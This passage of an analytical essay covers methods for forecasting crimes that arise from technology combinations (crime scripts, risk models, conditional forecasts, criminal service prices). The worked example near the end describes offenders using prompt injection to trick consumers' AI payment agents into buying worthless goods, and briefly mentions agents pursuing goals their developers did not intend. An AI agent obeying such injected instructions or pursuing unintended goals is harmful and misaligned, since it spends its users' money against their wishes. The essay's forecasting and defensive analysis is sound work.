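Adding the missing services would make the list harder to search. Twenty more entries would raise the number of pairs from 1,035 to 2,145. Many harms, such as romance baiting, need at least three parts, and the original 46 technologies make 15,180 groups of three (46 × 45 × 44 ÷ 6). At an hour each, one person working 40 hours a week would need about six months to assess all the original pairs and more than seven years to assess the groups of three, unless an AI model did the first sorting. Ash and colleagues found some larger groups in their reading, such as AI, blockchain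 and the internet of things, but only ones that included one of their 11 pairs.

### Running the method in 2011

A team following the same steps in 2011, two years before CryptoLocker, would probably have missed the combination of malware and Bitcoin.

Malware would probably not have made the list, because it was decades old and reports on emerging technology mostly cover promising inventions. Ash and colleagues count an old technology as emerging if it has a new application, but somebody has to notice the application first. Bitcoin was new enough, but its price swings that year would have ruled it out, because the team excluded technologies with limited or contradictory evidence about their near-term prospects.

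The search dates would also have excluded the most useful papers, von Solms and Naccache's from 1992 and Young and Yung's from 1996, because a window of the same length would have started in 2008.

A more generous version of the test puts malware on the shortlist, because so many security papers mention it that it would have scored near the top. A researcher looking for varied technologies to pair with malware might then have tried Bitcoin, but that choice would have come from the researcher's judgment, since the count would have ranked the pair low. Even then, the review might have concentrated on thieves stealing bitcoin from infected computers, the same mistake that Project 2020 made.

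The method is better suited to finding weaknesses in products that combine technologies, such as connected medical devices, than to predicting what offenders will do, because engineers write papers about such products. Offenders rarely publish their plans, and they can use anything that already works.

### Asking experts instead

DSIT also funded a study of expert opinion, published on the same day. For *Securing converged technologies*, Dwyer and Brough (2025) held 16 interviews of about an hour each and a three-hour workshop with four other people, all in January and February 2025. They asked the experts which technologies and combinations would matter most for cybersecurity over the next 10 to 15 years.

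The experts found this difficult. Some named pairs, and five of the nine pairs they named included AI. The most common pair was AI with quantum technologies. No one named a group of three or more. The experts also mentioned 20 single technologies, and Dwyer and Brough could match all of them to NATO's or the EU's published lists. Many of the experts cited such lists. Ash and colleagues had also started partly from a NATO report, so any agreement between the two British studies is weaker evidence than it looks.

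The 20 technologies included cryptocurrencies and social media, but none of the nine pairs combined either of them with AI. One expert came close to describing an AI-assisted scam while discussing phishing. The expert said a model could hold friendly conversations with many people at once, then pass the promising ones to a human for "the last mile". Scam centres already divided their work in much this way, although workers still supervised the chat. The expert reached this idea by thinking about how an offender spends time, which suggests that asking about the steps of a crime may work better than asking about technologies.

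Dwyer and Brough explain the difficulty by arguing that technical capability alone does not determine which combinations matter. They point to three other influences:

- **Geopolitics.** Governments fund some technologies and restrict access to others, for example through export controls.
- **Markets.** Companies rush to add features that sell. One expert expected unforeseen problems with Microsoft's Copilot because firms had hurried AI into their products without enough testing.
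- **Everyday use.** Six experts gave the smartphone as an example. Its effects on security depended on mobile networks, app businesses, social media and new habits as well as on the device.

One expert criticised "flat pack" exercises that assemble the future by slotting capabilities together, and compared the future to a brownfield site, where builders must work around what is already there. This criticism applies quite well to the pairings study. Another expert observed that attackers have no incentive to innovate more than they need to, which fits Lyne and MacColl's account of ransomware gangs.

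The experts' main advice was to watch technologies that are close to deployment instead of early research, because many security effects become clear only when people start using a product. Waiting until deployment gives less warning, however. Forecasters who waited for Bitcoin's launch could still have foreseen ransomware, but they would have had to connect the currency with extortion. The experts also suggested a long-term task force drawn from industry, government and several academic fields.

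The researchers recruited 19 of the 20 participants from their own cybersecurity network, and they warn against generalising from the results. Most participants worked in policy, computer science or defence. The listed fields don't include policing or banking, where people are more likely to know how offenders collect money. The interviews covered a very broad subject in an hour, without a structured forecasting method. The results are fair evidence that experts don't readily produce new combinations when asked, but they don't show what the same people could do with more time and better questions.

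### Combinations or areas of concern

A warning about a combination of technologies is testable if someone can say what evidence would count against it. The warning that protein design software could defeat DNA-order screening was testable.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) grew out of workshops that more than 300 people attended. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, paid for the project. The report pairs AI with whole fields: biology, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, information and military systems. It uses a standard formula from national security,

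risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where threat is itself intent × capability. Vaccination against polio, for example, greatly reduced people's vulnerability and so cut the risk without eliminating the virus. The federation warns against treating the formula as a literal equation, because the terms affect one another, as when attackers adapt to a new defence. The formula also has no separate term for whether an offender can get paid. In a crime such as ransomware, that would have to be part of intent or capability, where an analyst could easily overlook it.

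The worst-case scenarios are more specific than the list of fields. In the biological scenario, AI supplies information, but laboratory skill and materials remain barriers. In the radiological scenario, AI makes planning easier, so access to radioactive material becomes the main constraint. Investigators could check the radiological claim by recording why such plots fail. If AI has had the predicted effect, a larger share should fail for lack of material rather than poor planning.

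The Federation of American Scientists presents these scenarios as stress tests and gives them no dates or probabilities. It avoids predicting a single future because it wants policies that would work in several. It recommends that governments make their forecasts explicit and measurable, and that they test AI models against particular routes to harm, including the real bottlenecks, though its own scenarios don't yet meet that standard.

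The United Nations University project is broader. Pauwels's *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* covers AI together with cyber technology, biotechnology, robotics, 3D printing and affective computing (software that detects or responds to emotions). The project's summary mentions scenarios but doesn't specify an offender, a missing part or a date. Its main proposal is a Global Foresight Observatory, where a UN team would bring together governments, companies and others to develop scenarios with a shared method. The observatory could produce testable forecasts if its members agreed to write them that way.

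| Source | What it names | Could later events count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and colleagues | 11 pairs, with possible attacks and affected industries | Partly, but it gives no dates or frequencies |
| Dwyer and Brough | Nine pairs suggested by experts | Hardly, since most are just two broad fields |
| Federation of American Scientists | AI with several fields, plus worst cases | In places, such as the claim about radioactive material |
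| Pauwels | AI with five fields | Not from the summary |

Turning one of these entries into a forecast takes only a few more details. "AI and the internet of things" could become the forecast that, by the end of 2028, offenders will have collected at least ten ransoms by feeding false sensor readings to AI systems that run factories. This specifies the tool, the target, the source of income and a deadline. It also makes it easier to see the obvious objection that gangs can already extort factories by locking their files or stealing their data.

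## Methods for finding a harmful combination early

A forecast about faked sensor readings in factories can be scored, but someone first has to think of the possibility and then judge how likely it is. Crime scripts and implications analysis mainly help people find a combination and its missing part, while quantitative risk models and conditional forecasts help them judge a combination they have already found.

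| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Crime script | Court files, interviews, forum posts | The stages of one crime and what each stage needs |
| Implications analysis | Past attacks, tests of AI capabilities | Routes from a capability to its effects on society, with signs to watch |
| Quantitative risk model | Crime statistics, test scores, expert estimates | A range for yearly losses, with and without AI |
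| Conditional forecast | A precise question and an assumption | Probabilities that later events can test |

### Crime scripts

In cognitive science, a script is the familiar sequence of steps in an activity, such as entering a restaurant, ordering, eating and paying. Cornish applied the idea to crime in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), and observed that successful prevention usually depends on knowing in detail how offenders commit one particular offence.

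To write a crime script, an analyst picks a narrow type of crime, gathers accounts of real cases, and lists the stages in order with the people, tools and services each stage needs. The analyst can then mark the stages where offenders tend to fail and ask what new technology would help them there. A script also includes old services, such as bank accounts and messaging apps, that a list of emerging technologies leaves out. An analyst who scripted the fake antivirus frauds of 2011 would have found that they depended on card payments, and could have asked what criminals might use instead.

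The result depends on how the analyst divides the crime into stages. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, argue that the concept of a script that Cornish borrowed was unclear, and too narrow for the research that now relies on it. Two teams can script similar crimes differently. The stages of fraud that Mai and colleagues used leave out cash-out, while those of Sundriyal and colleagues end with it, so only the second script would prompt an analyst to ask whether AI helps with laundering.

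Sundriyal and colleagues' data also suggest that few offenders could describe a whole script. Of the 50,761 accounts they studied on the darknet forum Dread, 71.6% posted about only one stage. Just 89 accounts were active in all three later stages (forging identities, acting against banks, and cashing out) and in at least one earlier stage.

The researchers also compared the overlap between stages with what chance would produce, by repeatedly shuffling users among communities while keeping the number of communities each user had joined. By chance, about 892 users would have been in both the bank stage and the cash-out stage, but only 259 were. One person can hold several accounts, so the real overlap may be larger. Still, an analyst who interviews only hackers will probably get a script with little detail about how the money is handled.

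Scripts also describe crimes that already happen. To use one for forecasting, an analyst has to change a stage and guess how offenders would adapt the other stages.

### Implications analysis

The research programme that Gekker and colleagues proposed for implications analysis in July 2026 has three phases:

1. Researchers work out which gaps in capability hold attackers back, trace how past cyberattacks came to have the effects they did, and record the cases in a shared dataset.
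2. They use the cases to model routes from a capability to a harm, and choose warning signs that a route is opening.
3. Governments and AI developers use the models to decide which capabilities to test for and what should trigger a response.

The first phase includes "capability bottleneck analysis", which means working out whether a new tool would remove the limit on attackers or only replace it with another. If AI found software flaws without any effort from attackers, for example, gangs might then run short of people to exploit them.

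Implications analysis is still a proposal, so it has no track record. The experts behind the agenda ranked it eighth for cost-effectiveness but outside their top ten for importance. Gekker and colleagues accept that perfect prediction is infeasible and warn that models go out of date as attackers and defenders adapt.

The proposal could also repeat some old mistakes, because its bottleneck analysis looks for gaps in offensive capability, whereas early ransomware lacked a payment channel. The suggested dataset would record attackers' capabilities, aims and constraints, their targets, the defences, the political setting and the outcome. An analyst could record payment under constraints, but the dataset wouldn't require it.

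Gekker and colleagues' example attacks, such as Stuxnet, NotPetya and Colonial Pipeline, are all famous because they did damage. A dataset of such cases would show what they had in common, but to show which parts were necessary, it would also have to include attacks that failed or earned nothing.

### Quantitative risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies four factors:

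yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The only model they print in full covers ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, their most likely values are 10 gangs making 200 attempts each per year. An attack must get through nine uncertain steps, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success, which multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs $815,000 on average, made up of $165,000 in ransom and $650,000 in recovery costs. Multiplying these values gives

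10 × 200 × 6.4% × $815,000 ≈ $104 million

Some of the inputs are rough guesses. To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals and multiplied by several assumed shares. They put the plausible range at 1 to 40 gangs, and changing that number alone would move the total from about $10 million to $417 million.

The researchers therefore used experts' ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times with different draws and experts to produce a distribution of possible losses.

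To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each factor would change if an AI system could complete certain tasks in two cybersecurity tests, one using hacking puzzles and the other real software flaws. Nine human experts gave estimates for the ransomware model above. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

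In seven of the nine models, AI available in late 2025 raised the expected loss. The increase was largest for invoice fraud by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across the models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. Estimated losses rose further for a future AI that could complete every task in the tests.

The count of seven is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The two decreases, for espionage and ransomware against large companies, are also doubtful. Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers but also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

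The published model includes the share of victims who pay, about 30%, as a variable that experts could change when estimating the effect of AI. The simulated experts expected little change, because payment depends mostly on a victim's finances, backups and insurance. Laundering is not a variable and appears only as a fee of 1% to 3% for mixing cryptocurrency, which the researchers judged too small to limit the number of attacks.

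The printed model also leaves out how gangs' income affects the number of gangs. If no victim paid, it would still give 2,000 attempts a year and $83 million in recovery costs, but real gangs would run out of money and stop. The model can therefore estimate how much an existing crime costs, but it would have missed Bitcoin's effect on extortion.

Forecasting from percentage increases also fails for new crimes, because the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and any percentage increase leaves them at zero. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new threats need a different method.

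### Conditional forecasts and scoring

Forecasters can still put a probability on a crime that nobody has committed, for instance with a forecast that is conditional on the launch of a payment service. They should also say how likely the harm is without the launch, because the difference shows how much they think it matters. The two answers combine as follows:

P(harm) = P(launch) × P(harm if launch) + P(no launch) × P(harm if no launch)

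In an invented example, a new payment service has a 30% chance of launching. A type of fraud has a 40% chance of becoming common if the service launches and 10% if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. A forecaster who later sees the service launch should raise the estimate from 19% to 40% without waiting for the first victims.

The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by forecasting 20%, 0.20 by forecasting 0% and 0.25 by forecasting 50%.

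Only one of the two conditional forecasts can be scored. If the payment service never launches, nobody finds out whether the 40% forecast was reasonable. The difference between the two forecasts may also have causes other than the launch, since a company might launch the service only where online payments are already growing, and fraud with them.

When harms are rare, it also takes many questions to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones by their scores. Suppose each of many harms has a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who correctly says 5% can expect a Brier score of 0.0475, and one who always says 1% can expect 0.0491, where lower is better. Telling them apart reliably would take several hundred questions, even though the second forecaster underestimates the danger fivefold.

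Many expert surveys use assumptions in this way but can't be scored. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over a five-year period. Assuming organisations took no further precautions, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. With practical precautions, the number fell to five.

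In the survey, "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Some categories overlap, so the same disaster might count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief. The survey can help governments set priorities, but they can't learn from it which technologies would have to combine.

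The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity questions were precise enough to show that forecasters had misjudged how fast AI would advance, although nobody could yet score their forecasts of an epidemic.

### Prices, payment options and sellers

Each of these methods works better with evidence that is available before losses occur. Prices of criminal services are useful because they can change daily, whereas the FBI publishes its loss figures once a year.

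The price of a fake account is one of the best measured examples. Most online platforms text a code to confirm a new account, and some companies use large banks of SIM cards to receive these codes for other people. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index that tracks the daily price of this service across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and rules requiring photo identification.

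They also examined the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but they found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp users can see the country code of an account's phone number, so anyone trying to influence an election needs local numbers, while a fake Facebook account can come from anywhere. A price is therefore a better signal when buyers can't easily switch to a substitute.

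The researchers think demand drove the price increases before elections, but a shortage of SIM cards would also have raised prices. In September 2025, for example, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers because of a new law. Providers also vary in quality. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider succeeded 21% of the time and another more than 90%. If both charged 26 cents per attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and less than 29 cents from the second.

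Analysts can use prices to help locate a bottleneck if they track several inputs to the same crime. If AI let scammers hold twice as many conversations, they would need more accounts, and the price of account verification should rise unless sellers could easily increase supply. A falling price suggests that an input is becoming easier to get, but it doesn't mean the crime will grow. For example, the falling price of access to hacked companies was not a reliable sign that ransomware would grow.

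The launch date of a new payment option matters less than the date when ordinary victims can use it, as with Bitcoin. An analyst could record how long it takes a beginner to send $500, whether the bank or company can reverse the payment, and what identification the recipient needs.

Specialist sellers are another sign, but it is easy to read too much into their advertisements. Hughes and colleagues argue that people overstate how much "Dark AI" (models with their safeguards removed) helps newcomers learn to hack. Newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. Sundriyal and colleagues found 109 mentions on Dread of criminal models such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, compared with 375 of ChatGPT.

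Attention can also reflect curiosity. In the Dread communities that trade stolen card data, threads about AI drew a median of eight comments, twice as many as other threads. In the hacking community, where AI was a common subject, they drew no more comments than other threads. Repeat customers, refunds and steady prices would be stronger evidence than comment counts that a seller offers something useful, as they were for the shop selling stolen cards.

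### Using AI to search combinations

AI models have become good at answering forecasting questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems were statistically tied on questions covering May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in spring 2025.

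Someone looking for a harmful combination has to think of the question to forecast, whereas on Metaculus a person has already written the question, set a deadline and decided what counts as a yes. Only if somebody had thought to ask might an AI system in 2011 have given a good probability that ransom payments in bitcoin would exceed $1 million by 2014.

AI could help by going through a long list of combinations and applying the same questions to each, such as who would commit the crime, how they would get paid and what they still lack. The technologies on Ash and colleagues' shortlist, for example, can be combined into 15,180 groups of three.

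Suppose, for illustration, that 15 of the 15,180 groups are dangerous, and that an AI system flags 90% of those (about 14) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (about 758). Human experts would then have 772 groups to assess instead of 15,180. At an hour per group, this would take one person about 19 weeks of full-time work. Only about one flag in 57 would be correct, so the experts would need to keep taking the list seriously after the first few dozen false alarms.

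Murray and colleagues' simulated experts offer some evidence about how well AI would judge the entries. On the ransomware model, their probability estimates were within 6 percentage points of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. They also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps because one model simulated all of them. A search that relied on a single model could miss the same kind of combination every time.

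Such a system is hard to test on past cases. A model trained on text about ransomware will connect malware with Bitcoin because that text already links them. A fairer test would be to have the system rank combinations now, keep the ranking unchanged, and compare it several years later with rankings by human experts and by a simple count of research papers.

### A worked example: AI agents that can spend money

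An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a trip. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). The agents can make purchases through accounts that the user connects.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers how an AI agent could end up organising a crime. The user might intend the crime, the agent might pursue a goal its developers did not want, or an outsider might interfere through *prompt injection*, slipping instructions into material that the agent reads. In the example here, a simple version of the last case, an offender tricks many strangers' agents into paying for worthless goods.

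| Part | Available in late 2026? | Likely supply |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that can pay | Yes | Growing, as companies sell them to consumers |
| Users who connect their accounts | Yes | Number unknown |
| A way to mislead the agent | Yes, prompt injection | Reliability against the newest agents uncertain |
| A way past spending limits and approvals | Depends on the product | Scarce if users must approve each payment |
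| An account to receive the money | Yes | Limited, because banks close accounts after complaints |
| A way to keep the money | Yes, including money mules | Limited where banks can reverse payments |

The likely bottleneck is receiving and keeping the money. Suppose 100,000 agents read an offender's web page and 1% of them, or 1,000, try to buy something for $50. If the bank closes the seller's account after 200 purchases, the offender takes at most $10,000, less any refunds. The offender could double that by opening a second account, but not by tricking more agents.

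This judgment could be wrong. If agents ask their users to approve every purchase, most of the attacks will fail before the money moves, and approval will be the bottleneck instead. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also argues that agents could soon hire people to do parts of a crime. An offender's own agent might therefore recruit money mules or people to open accounts. But fraudsters could already recruit mules cheaply by email, yet mules still seem to have been scarce.

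Offenders also need a reason to change what they do. Lyne and MacColl argue that criminals mostly innovate when they lose an old source of income. If they are right, gangs that still make money from fake investments may not start using AI agents for some time.

Two questions would make the forecast testable:

1. Will the FBI's internet crime report for 2027 give losses of at least $10 million from payments that AI agents made after an outsider misled them? The report settles the question if it appears by 31 July 2028. Scams in which AI only wrote or spoke to the victim do not count. The question is void if the report does not count these payments separately or appears late.
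2. By 31 December 2028, will prosecutors in the United States, Britain or an EU country have charged someone with taking money from at least 100 people by misleading their AI agents? An official announcement or court document settles it. The condition is that, on 31 December 2027, at least two of Google, Meta and OpenAI offer agents that can send money to another person's bank account without the user approving each transfer. The companies' published instructions settle whether they do.

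The rule for voiding the first question matters because the FBI did not count AI-related complaints separately until 2025. Without the rule, a "no" could mean that the losses were small or that nobody had counted them. The second question avoids that problem but will tend to understate the harm, since charges can come years after a crime.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, a forecaster might give the first question a probability of 10%, assuming it is not void, and the second 20% if the companies offer such transfers and 8% if they don't. If there is a 50% chance that the companies offer them, the overall probability for the second question would be 14%.

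These estimates should rise if banks begin treating an agent's payments as final, or if sellers begin offering accounts set up to receive money from agents and their customers return to buy more. A rise in the price of such accounts would also be a warning if there were signs that offenders were buying more of them.

Spending caps, delays on first payments to a new recipient, and required approval should lower the estimates. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked detailed, auditable permissions for agents third in importance among AI security priorities. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing agents, but the case for spending limits does not depend on that ranking.

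The forecast already assumes that offenders can mislead some current agents, so a new demonstration of prompt injection should change the estimates only a little unless it works on many of them.
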